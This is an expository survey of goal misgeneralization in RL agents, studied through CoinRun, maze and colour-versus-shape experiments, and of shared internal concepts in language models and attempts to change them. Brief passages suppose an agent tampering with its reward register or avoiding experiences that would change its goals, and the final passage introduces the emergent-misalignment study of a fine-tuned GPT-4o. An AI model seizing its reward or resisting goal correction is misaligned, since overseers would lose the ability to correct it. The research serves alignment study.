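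Training selects agents for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red thing in its surroundings. Training then favours agents that head for the goal, or for anything red, just as much as agents that pursue reward itself. The same applies to colour and shape in the eight-stimulus task.

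Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that once a system understands the world well, it will get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to produce reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will favour the first approach over time. Steven Byrnes replied that an agent may come to want the task completed while task and reward still coincide, and may then avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Christiano answered that this works only if reward matches the task perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that when rewards come from human feedback, an agent could nearly always do slightly better by thinking about what the human will reward. Byrnes replied that other pressures in training can outweigh a small advantage in reward.

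Turner and Christiano disagree about which goal an agent will have after a cell in its partition splits into reward and the task. An agent with no concept of reward can't favour reward over the task, whatever its training selects for. Once it learns how its training works, it represents the two separately, and its goal could follow either. Turner expects the agent to keep pursuing whatever it was already pursuing, while Christiano expects continued training to shift its goal towards reward. The answer probably depends on how often reward and the task conflict during training after the agent can tell them apart. The 2022 exchange included no experiments that measured this.

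*Disentangling Shard Theory* describes one way an agent might come to value reward itself. An agent with a large exploration bonus might learn that a register in its hardware stores the reward, become curious about setting it to a high value, and fail to consider how this would change its goals. All of these steps would have to occur, but none seems far-fetched for a very capable agent.

#### The pointers problem

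People mostly value things they infer but never observe directly. Someone who wants a friend to be happy sees only the friend's face and behaviour, but would not be satisfied with a perfect actor in the friend's place. Human values depend on hidden variables in people's own world models, so it isn't obvious how to direct a system with a different model towards the same things. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*.

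The indistinguishability argument rules out preferences only when the agent's internal states are the same at the moment of choice. An agent can therefore prefer one of two futures even if it won't be able to tell them apart once it gets there. For example, a person can prefer a happy friend to a perfect actor even if both would produce the same stimuli from then on, because the two options have been described differently and the person's model represents them differently when the person chooses.

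The problem would be easier if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true. An AI system would then have roughly the same hidden variables as people do, and a designer might find the right one and connect it to the system's choices. Wentworth has proposed a version of this called "retargeting the search", in which a designer finds the process that searches for plans inside a capable system and points it at the learned concept that represents human values. If the hypothesis is false, the system may have no such concept. For example, if an agent's encoder has only a red cell and a blue cell, a designer can't make the agent seek crosses by adjusting the readout.

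#### A wrong concept or no single concept

An agent may have the right concept but make choices that don't depend on it. Nate Soares, who also works on AI alignment, describes two ways in which a system that seems to make people happy could turn out badly. In one, the system pursues a single concept that resembles happiness in training but differs from it in unusual cases, so a more powerful version locks people in cells and gives them opiates. In the other, the system pursues several things other than happiness, such as energy and memory. These drives happened to balance in a way that pleased people during training, but the balance fails once the system becomes more capable.

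These failures need different remedies. If a system has a slightly wrong concept, the concept's boundaries need correcting, especially for cases unlike its training. A system with a mixture of drives first has to acquire one concept that governs its choices. Soares thinks "misgeneralization", a common name for both failures, fits the mixture of drives particularly badly. Early humans never pursued a concept of reproductive success, so their descendants' invention of condoms didn't result from stretching that concept too far.

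Soares argues that understanding a concept is separate from pursuing it, in reply to people who expect the problem to disappear as systems become more intelligent. Their reason is that even current language models can explain why drugging everyone wouldn't count as making them happy. But a system could distinguish happiness from drugged contentment when answering questions, while the part that drives its actions gives both the same value. The merging would then be in valuation, so a more accurate world model wouldn't remove it.

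Behaviour in simple tests may not reveal which kind of system produced it. Suppose one agent in the eight-stimulus task values only colour, at 1 for red and −1 for blue. A second agent sums two drives, one worth 0.6 for red or −0.6 for blue, and the other worth 0.4 for a cross or −0.4 for a ring. It values a red ring at 0.2 and a blue cross at −0.2, so both agents touch every red object and leave every blue one. They differ only when a red cross and a red ring appear together and the agent can touch just one. The first agent has no preference, while the second chooses the cross because it values the cross at 1 and the ring at 0.2.

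## Experiments on which features a learned goal follows

Two agents that touch red crosses, one because they are red and the other because they are crosses, can behave identically until a red cross and a red ring appear together. To test trained networks in a similar way, researchers keep two features together throughout training, then separate them and record which one the agent pursues.

In many of these tests the agent remains skilful but pursues something its designer didn't intend. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of it in deep reinforcement learning. In such cases the reward is correct, but the agent earns little of it. An agent that gets stuck or moves aimlessly in a new situation doesn't count, because it has lost its capabilities. Nor does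 an agent that exploits a badly chosen reward, because it still scores well.

To make "competently" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. The agent may be pursuing one of a list of possible goals, or it may be following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, a policy that headed for the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so other experiments use simpler measures, such as how soon the agent reaches an object.

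### Coins, corners and keys

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested the agents on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end. They missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it may have influenced them somewhat.

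Moving right and reaching the coin earned the same reward in training, just as colour and shape do in the eight-stimulus task. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it far more often, and doing so in a larger share of levels increased this further.

In a less encouraging maze experiment, an agent that always found cheese in the top right-hand corner during training went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner. The agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

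In another maze, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. So an agent can come to value a means to reward as if it were the goal.

The CoinRun network had two readouts, one choosing actions and the other estimating value, and they followed different features. Across 950 images, the value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. The value readout seems to have favoured being at the wall, while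 the action readout favoured moving right, so the network may have had more than one goal.

### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggested that colour influenced its choice more than shape. But shrinking the picture often erased the red line, so in many trials the agent may not have seen it.

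Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the task with small mazes in which both objects were always visible. This cut a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. A competent agent reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for one that moved at random. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

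Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the training mazes. Most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by how the picture encodes colour. The network receives separate red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

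| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |
| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green colour channel. If it uses only the green channel, it can't see a red line, so it goes for the yellow gem and appears to prefer colour. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, the same agent sees both, but only the line looks exactly as it did in training, so it goes for the line and appears to prefer shape. Both channels work equally well in training, so the random seed can determine which one the agent uses.

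Tests with black backgrounds partly support this explanation. Of 100 new agents, about as many preferred red lines as green ones, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned about shape as well.

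Another 100 agents, trained to reach a red line against black, split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. They should have preferred the yellow line, because the red line is visible only in the red channel, where a yellow line looks identical. Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation for this result.

Individual agents can also differ greatly from the rest. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable. An experiment with five or ten seeds would almost certainly miss such an agent.

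Choices alone don't show whether an agent that relies on the red channel merges red and yellow lines in perception or only in valuation.

### Preferences after one or two stages of training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how an agent's whole training history affects what it pursues. The agents moved through 8 by 8 mazes, seen as images of 128 by 128 pixels. They received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object, which ended the episode, and −0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. The goal was always one of 12 objects: a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue.

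They first trained one agent for each object. They then copied each agent and trained each copy further on one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. For their model, they added agents trained with a distractor, a second object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

Each test maze contained two objects from a set of 24, which included a new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond). For each agent and each of the 276 possible pairs, Brown and Young ran 100 episodes and counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

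#### Consistent choices

Training never required an agent to choose between two rewarded objects, so its choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score V, as in chess ratings, and assumed that an agent prefers A to B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B)))

This restricts which sets of choices are possible. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each difference in score is about 1, so it should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences even among objects they had never encountered in training.

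#### Which features mattered

Averaging the scores of all objects with a given feature shows how strongly an agent values that feature. Shape usually had a stronger effect than colour. The cross had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But the balance between shape and colour depended on the object the agent was trained on. The agent trained on a red cross valued crosses more than red objects, whereas the one trained on a red diamond strongly valued red objects and only weakly valued diamonds.

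The two experiments used very different stimuli, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the 89% preference for the yellow gem. In the largest of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an object covered at most four pixels of the shrunken picture, which leaves little shape to recognise. Brown and Young drew each object in a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Their red, blue and green objects also used one colour channel each, while yellow uses two. Neither result supports a general rule that agents follow colour or shape.

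Brown and Young also observed what they call *feature confusion*, in which training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another. For example, training on crosses tended to make rings less attractive.

#### Old goals and new ones

Agents kept much of what they had learned in the first stage. One agent learned to seek a blue diamond in the first stage and a red cross in the second. It came to value crosses but still valued blue objects and diamonds, which no longer brought a reward.

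When the two goals shared a feature, the value the agent had already learned for that feature interfered with learning the value of the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more strongly than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. This resembles blocking in animal learning. The agent already approached red objects, so it reached the red cross without having to learn about its shape. The learning curves are consistent with this. Reward usually dropped after the goal changed, then recovered, but in some cases it didn't drop when the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued.

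As a result, the order of the stages mattered a lot when the goals shared a feature and little when they didn't. Agents trained on more features also pursued a wider range of objects.

### A model of how the preferences form

Brown and Young tried to predict these preferences from the sequence of training goals alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten adjustable numbers and simulates how training would change them.

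1. Each object has a list φ of ten numbers, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. Its own colour and shape have a 1, and the rest are 0.
2. An agent has ten *latent variables*, w. The value it gives to an object is v = φ · Sw, where S is a matrix shared by all agents. S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much learning about one feature affects another.
3. In a maze with one object, the agent reaches it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). With two objects, the probabilities of reaching the first, the second and neither are in the proportions e^(v₁), e^(v₂) and 1.
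4. To simulate a stage of training without a distractor, the method repeatedly changes w in the direction that increases J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The term h(p) is largest at p = ½, so it discourages certainty, and τ sets its strength.
5. The second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced.

The direction of each change in w is

∇J = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

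This is zero when v = 1/τ, so the object's value settles there. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives a value of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal. The agents usually did their task, but the model allows for failures.

Because w moves only along Sᵀφ, training on an object φ also changes the value of any other object φ′, by

(1/τ − v) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ)/(φ · SSᵀφ)

The first factor is how far the trained object's value still has to rise, much like surprise in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The second is how similar the two objects are under the matrix SSᵀ. Brown and Young therefore interpret SSᵀ as a measure of how similarly the agents treat different features. Its diagonal entries show how strongly each feature drives generalization: 8.88 for the cross, 6.14 for the ring, 4.52 for red and 1.59 for black.

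The fitted matrix can be applied to the red rings and blue crosses of the eight-stimulus task. The formula gives the values below if every object's value starts at zero and each stage runs until the trained object's value reaches 1.43. The fitted model starts slightly below zero and runs for 100 steps, so its predictions would differ a little.

| Training | Value of a red cross | Value of a red ring | Value of a blue cross |
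|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.43 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Red diamond | 0.60 | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.43 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.86 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

An agent trained only on the red cross should prefer a blue cross to a red ring. If it learned about red diamonds first, it should prefer the red ring. In that case, the red cross already has a value of 0.60 when the second stage begins, so less learning remains, and red starts with more value than the cross shape.

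#### Predictive fit

The model has 57 fitted numbers: 55 in S, plus τ and the starting value of w. The researchers measured its errors with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the predicted frequencies move away from the observed ones. They compared the model with several variants.

| Model | Fitted to and tested on all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
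|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Adds values for pairs of features, without confusion | 0.161 | 0.201 |
| No confusion between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives all three outcomes equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

No model that adds up separate values for colour and shape could have an error below 0.125 on the full data, so latent policy gradients achieves about 89% of the improvement over equal probabilities that such a model could make. Its error was almost as low, at 0.153, on training histories left out of the fitting. It correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither.

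The comparison with the last-stage model is strong evidence that early training matters. The evidence that the model captures the effect of order is much weaker, since ignoring order raises the error only from 0.151 to 0.153. Order does affect the agents with shared features, but it accounts for little of the overall variation.

The experiments used one kind of network, one training algorithm and at most two training stages. Each training history was run with only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar histories serve the same purpose as repeated seeds. Their argument is reasonable for averages over many agents, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results are a reason for caution about any single agent, such as the one trained on a red diamond and then a red cross.

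### Perception or valuation

If all the agents perceived two features as one, SSᵀ would represent them as the same feature, and training on one would change the value of both equally. No pair of features in the fitted matrix is close to identical. The two most similar, the diamond and the circle, score 0.41 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Red and blue score about −0.10.

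On average, the agents distinguished colours and shapes, but an individual agent may have merged some pairs of objects in perception. One could test a pair by freezing the encoder and training a new readout to choose between the two objects. Brown and Young studied only behaviour, but other researchers have examined the internals of similar agents.

#### A coin feature

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined a CoinRun network by calculating how much each part of a hidden layer contributed to the network's value estimate. In the third of five filter layers, they found features for coins, buzzsaws, enemies and several kinds of wall. In one frame, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature, and the estimated chance of completing the level briefly rose from 95% to 98%.

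To check that the features did what they seemed to do, the researchers edited the weights to make the network blind to buzzsaws. Collisions with buzzsaws then ended 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while the rate of other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible in the picture, the original network hit them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. Even deleting a feature by hand doesn't guarantee that the stimuli that feature distinguishes will merge.

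This network learned a slightly different version of the game from Langosco and colleagues' agents, so the two sets of results can't simply be combined. But the results make it plausible that an agent that runs past a misplaced coin still represents the coin. If so, the agent perceives the difference between a level with a coin in the middle and the same level without one, but merges the two when it assigns them value.

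The features a network learns also depend on how varied its training is. When Hilton and colleagues trained networks on only 100 levels, the features tended to respond to irrelevant background objects, and the value estimate rose smoothly, as if the network had memorised how long each level took. These networks completed fewer than two thirds of new levels, compared with more than 99% for networks trained on 100,000 levels.

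#### Cheese that the network sometimes ignores

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using one of the networks that had learned to find cheese near the top right-hand corner. They put it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "the corner" is too simple a description of its goal. They could predict its choice 82.4% of the time from three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the paths divide. The network was more likely to go for nearby cheese, even after they controlled for path length.

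A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 map of the maze. The researchers found 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. This changed the network's most likely action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, although they also carry a little other information.

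Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, a single point in one channel, to a high value. The agent often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Moving the cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways to track it.

The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. When it ignored the edited location, the signal was present because the experimenters had put it there. Later layers either failed to pass it on or gave it too little weight to affect the choice. This network can therefore ignore the cheese without merging cheese locations in the encoder. This is much stronger evidence for a difference in valuation than any behavioural test provides, but it comes from one network, and the same may not hold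 for features such as colour and shape.

### Choosing training levels by regret

In CoinRun, a small share of levels with misplaced coins was enough to change the agents' behaviour. In other settings, such levels may be too rare, or the designer may not know in advance which features need separating. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result.

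A level is *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue a proxy goal perfectly there and still fall short on the true goal. For example, a maze is distinguishing when the cheese is away from the corner. An agent's *regret* on a level is the best achievable reward minus its expected reward.

Suppose 1% of training mazes are distinguishing, and an agent that always goes to the corner loses a reward of 1 in each of them. Its average loss is only 0.01, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But its regret on each distinguishing maze is 1. If an adversary chooses the mazes with the highest regret, the agent will train on the mazes where it makes this mistake.

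Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results about this difference, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1 in the first.

- Suppose training finds some policy within ε of the best average reward. If at most a fraction ε of the training levels are distinguishing, that policy may pursue the proxy goal perfectly and do badly when distinguishing levels become common.
- Suppose training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible. Then its expected reward is within ε of the best possible for every mixture of the available levels.

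The second result holds because the theorem assumes that the policy receives full information about the level. One policy can then act optimally on every level, so the lowest worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε on any level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. The first result shows only that goal misgeneralization can happen under ordinary training, not that it will.

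The guarantee is weaker if an agent's observations don't fully identify the level. Suppose touching a red cross gives a reward of 1 and touching a red ring gives a reward of −1, but the agent can't distinguish them. If it touches red objects with probability p, its regret is 1 − p for the cross and p for the ring. The lowest worst-case regret is 0.5, at p = 0.5. Training on levels chosen by regret would reveal the problem but couldn't solve it unless the agent had more information.

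#### Results in grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the approach in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests task. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

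With ordinary training on random levels, about 10% of levels had to be distinguishing to prevent goal misgeneralization in the corner and keys tasks. In the dish task, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

The regret-based methods keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on them. PLR⊥ stores only levels drawn from the training distribution, while ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods avoided goal misgeneralization when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best reward for each level, it was very robust in all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

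Without that information, the methods had to estimate regret from the highest reward that any earlier attempt at the level had earned. This failed badly in the keys task, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels in that task have few chests, so the agent rarely earns a high reward by chance. The highest earned reward is then too low, which makes the estimated regret too small, and the level doesn't enter the store.

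The methods also struggled when distinguishing levels almost never came up. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When its changes could do this, ACCEL avoided goal misgeneralization even though the original training levels included no distinguishing ones.

In all these experiments, the program that generated the mazes also supplied the correct reward for every level. A designer can't calculate the agent's regret in a situation without first deciding what the agent should do there. In the eight-stimulus task, an adversary could present a red ring, but someone would first have to specify the reward for touching it.

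## Shared concepts in language models and attempts to change them

The same idea can appear in a language model's input in many forms. "Small", "petit" and "小" are different tokens, and by the injectivity theorem the prompts that contain them almost surely produce different last-token states. Those states can still share a feature that represents the meaning and responds to all three words. To find out whether the later layers use that feature, researchers have to change it and see how the output changes.

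### One concept in several languages

Researchers first have to break a layer's activations into simpler pieces. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite each pattern of activations as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. A *cross-layer transcoder* uses similar directions to imitate part of the model's computation, so researchers can trace how one direction affects the next. An *internal feature* here means a direction that responds to a recognisable property, such as smallness.

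In its 2025 circuit-tracing work, Anthropic found that its Claude models use some of the same internal features for English, French and Chinese. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in each language. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in the simplified diagrams of the computation for all three languages.

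The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time. When they suppressed the features for "opposite" and inserted features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. Replacing the features for size with features for heat made the model give the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language. Replacing the features that identify the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym swap needed about four times the natural activation to take effect, so the features are probably only part of the mechanism.

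"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" measures how much languages share features by comparing the features active on a paragraph with those active on its translation, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were largely specific to each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different alphabets. English was still privileged, since the multilingual features often had stronger direct effects on English output words than on those in other languages.

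*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages to test whether models share representations across languages only because English dominates the training text. Shared representations formed even when no language was dominant, and changing a few language features in the final layers changed the output language. The paper attributes the sharing to the architecture. The results count against English dominance as the explanation, but texts in different languages also describe much the same world, which could favour sharing under many architectures.

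#### One representation, several readouts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in 2026, looks for internal features by their effect on what the model might output later. For each layer, the method calculates how a small change in the activations would alter the model's current and future outputs, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. To swap two concepts, the experimenters exchange the activity along the concepts' directions and leave everything else in the layer unchanged.

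When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" were active in its middle layers. Swapping them for the directions for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from 大 (big) to 长 (long).

The same swap can also work across several tasks. After the experimenters swapped France for China, the model answered prompts about France with China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 tasks involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps made the intended answer the most likely. Doubling the swaps' strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

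The swap did not affect some tasks. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage whose language was never named, and the experimenters exchanged its internal representation of Spanish for that of French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into it. The results were similar across eight passages. The processes that continue a text must therefore get its language from something other than the swapped representation.

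The effect of the swap therefore depends on the readout. A small part of a representation can also have a large effect. The token directions accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in a typical concept's representation. In trials where the model had to name something it was thinking of, swapping that part brought the replacement into the top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

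### Drawings, text and photographs

In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) looked for concepts shared between written descriptions and drawings made of text. One drawing was a face built from keyboard characters, and another was SVG code, which lists the position and size of each shape. Using a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found a feature that responded to the eyes in both drawings and to descriptions of eyes in several languages.

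The feature depends on context. It activated on an "@" only after enough of the face had appeared, and moving the eyes above the rest of the drawing stopped it from activating. The model therefore infers the shared concept from the drawing's arrangement, since a lone "@" has nothing to do with eyes.

For the interventions, the researchers asked a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to draw a face in the style of a smiling one. Suppressing a "say smile" feature produced a frown, with a straight mouth at intermediate strength. Strengthening a "say cat" feature added ears and whiskers. Features that lead the model to produce a concept worked better than features that respond to seeing it, so perception and production don't seem to share all their features. Tarng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and the model received all the drawings as text.

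In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, four models that represent images and text in one space. They trained sparse autoencoders on 600,000 representations of captioned photographs. For each feature, they calculated the share of its average activity that came from images, where a share near one half would mean that the feature responded to both images and text. Almost every feature responded almost exclusively to one or the other.

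Many of these features nevertheless pointed in directions that had little to do with whether the input was an image or text. Suppose the first of two coordinates records whether the input is an image or text, and the second records "dog". An image feature might point along (0.3, 0.95) and a text feature along (−0.3, 0.95). The cosine of the angle between the two features is 0.82, and a readout that uses only the second coordinate would treat them alike. To find such pairs, Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for features that respond to matching images and captions and point in similar directions.

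Their evidence covers when features are active and how they are arranged, so it supports causal claims less strongly than the swapping experiments do. The choice of features is also partly arbitrary. When the researchers repeated the training with new random seeds, the 4,096 features matched poorly, with an average similarity of 0.16. The 512 most active features, which accounted for about 99% of the activity, matched at 0.92. Claims about common features are therefore much more reliable than claims about rare ones.

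### Convergence between models

All this evidence concerns sharing within one model, whereas the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is about similarity between models. It holds that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even if one learns from images and another from text. Two models could have identical representations without either one merging any stimuli. The hypothesis is closer to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which also predicts agreement between separately trained systems.

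Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned images. The vision model represented the images and the language model represented the captions. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten images nearest to its image and the ten captions nearest to its caption. If three of those captions belong to three of those images, the pair scores 0.3. The average score over all pairs measures how much the two models agree about which items are similar. In their data, more capable language models agreed more closely with vision models.

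*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between models "overwhelming" but finds no consensus about what they converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) surveys similar findings for text, images, sound and brain recordings. In one study, an algorithm matched image classes to words using only the similarities within each set, with no paired examples. The resulting classifier labelled 51.1% of small photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

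#### Corrections for size and depth

Other measures compare all the similarities at once. The most common is *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), where a score of 1 means that two models' patterns of similarity are the same except for scale. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large models can score highly on CKA by chance. A wider layer has more coordinates, which gives more opportunities for chance correlations in a limited sample. A deeper model has more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair, so the highest score rises with the number of pairs even when the layers are unrelated.

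Their correction shuffles the items in one model many times, which destroys any real correspondence, and repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. A threshold τ marks the top 5% of the resulting scores. A raw score s then becomes

max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0]

For example, if τ is 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 falls to 0.20, and any score below 0.25 becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in CKA with model size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. For example, two models might place three items in the same order of distance from a fourth, but at distances of 1, 2 and 3 in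 one model and 1, 10 and 100 in the other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in how local they are.

#### Fine detail

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that even the neighbour result reflects only broad categories. Among 1,024 varied images, the nearest picture to a car may be the only other vehicle. Among millions, the nearest neighbour in a vision model can be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it is a caption about the same make. The table gives the agreement between one vision model and one language model as the set grows.

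| Neighbours compared | 1,024 pairs to choose from | 15 million pairs to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The larger set makes the test harder, but two models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on large sets. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the set, agreement between image and text models stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction was probably agreement about categories.

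Longer captions narrowed the gap only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail in the captions explains only part of it. Recent language models partly continued the original trend on the original language-prediction tests, but on tests of reasoning and knowledge their agreement with the vision model levelled off.

Some of the similarity among language models may come from shared architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 for models with random weights and 0.612 for trained ones, so training made them less alike. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models have learned the same things about the world. Width can also inflate CKA scores.

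Even genuine agreement would not reveal its cause. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem and suggests that some measured alignment reflects spurious correlations. Two agents trained on red crosses and blue rings could have identical colour partitions, but their agreement wouldn't show that the reward was for redness. Ramidi and Scharp accept that shared structure exists but reject the conclusion that it reveals a fundamental level of reality, because it could also come from the training methods or from the human, earthly origin of the data. The evidence for agreement is much stronger for broad categories than for the boundaries between similar things, and those boundaries determine how an agent treats an unfamiliar case.

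### When a narrow fault spreads

If a model uses the same internal feature in many situations, training it in one of them can change its behaviour in the others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found an example, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the assistant didn't mention. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers.

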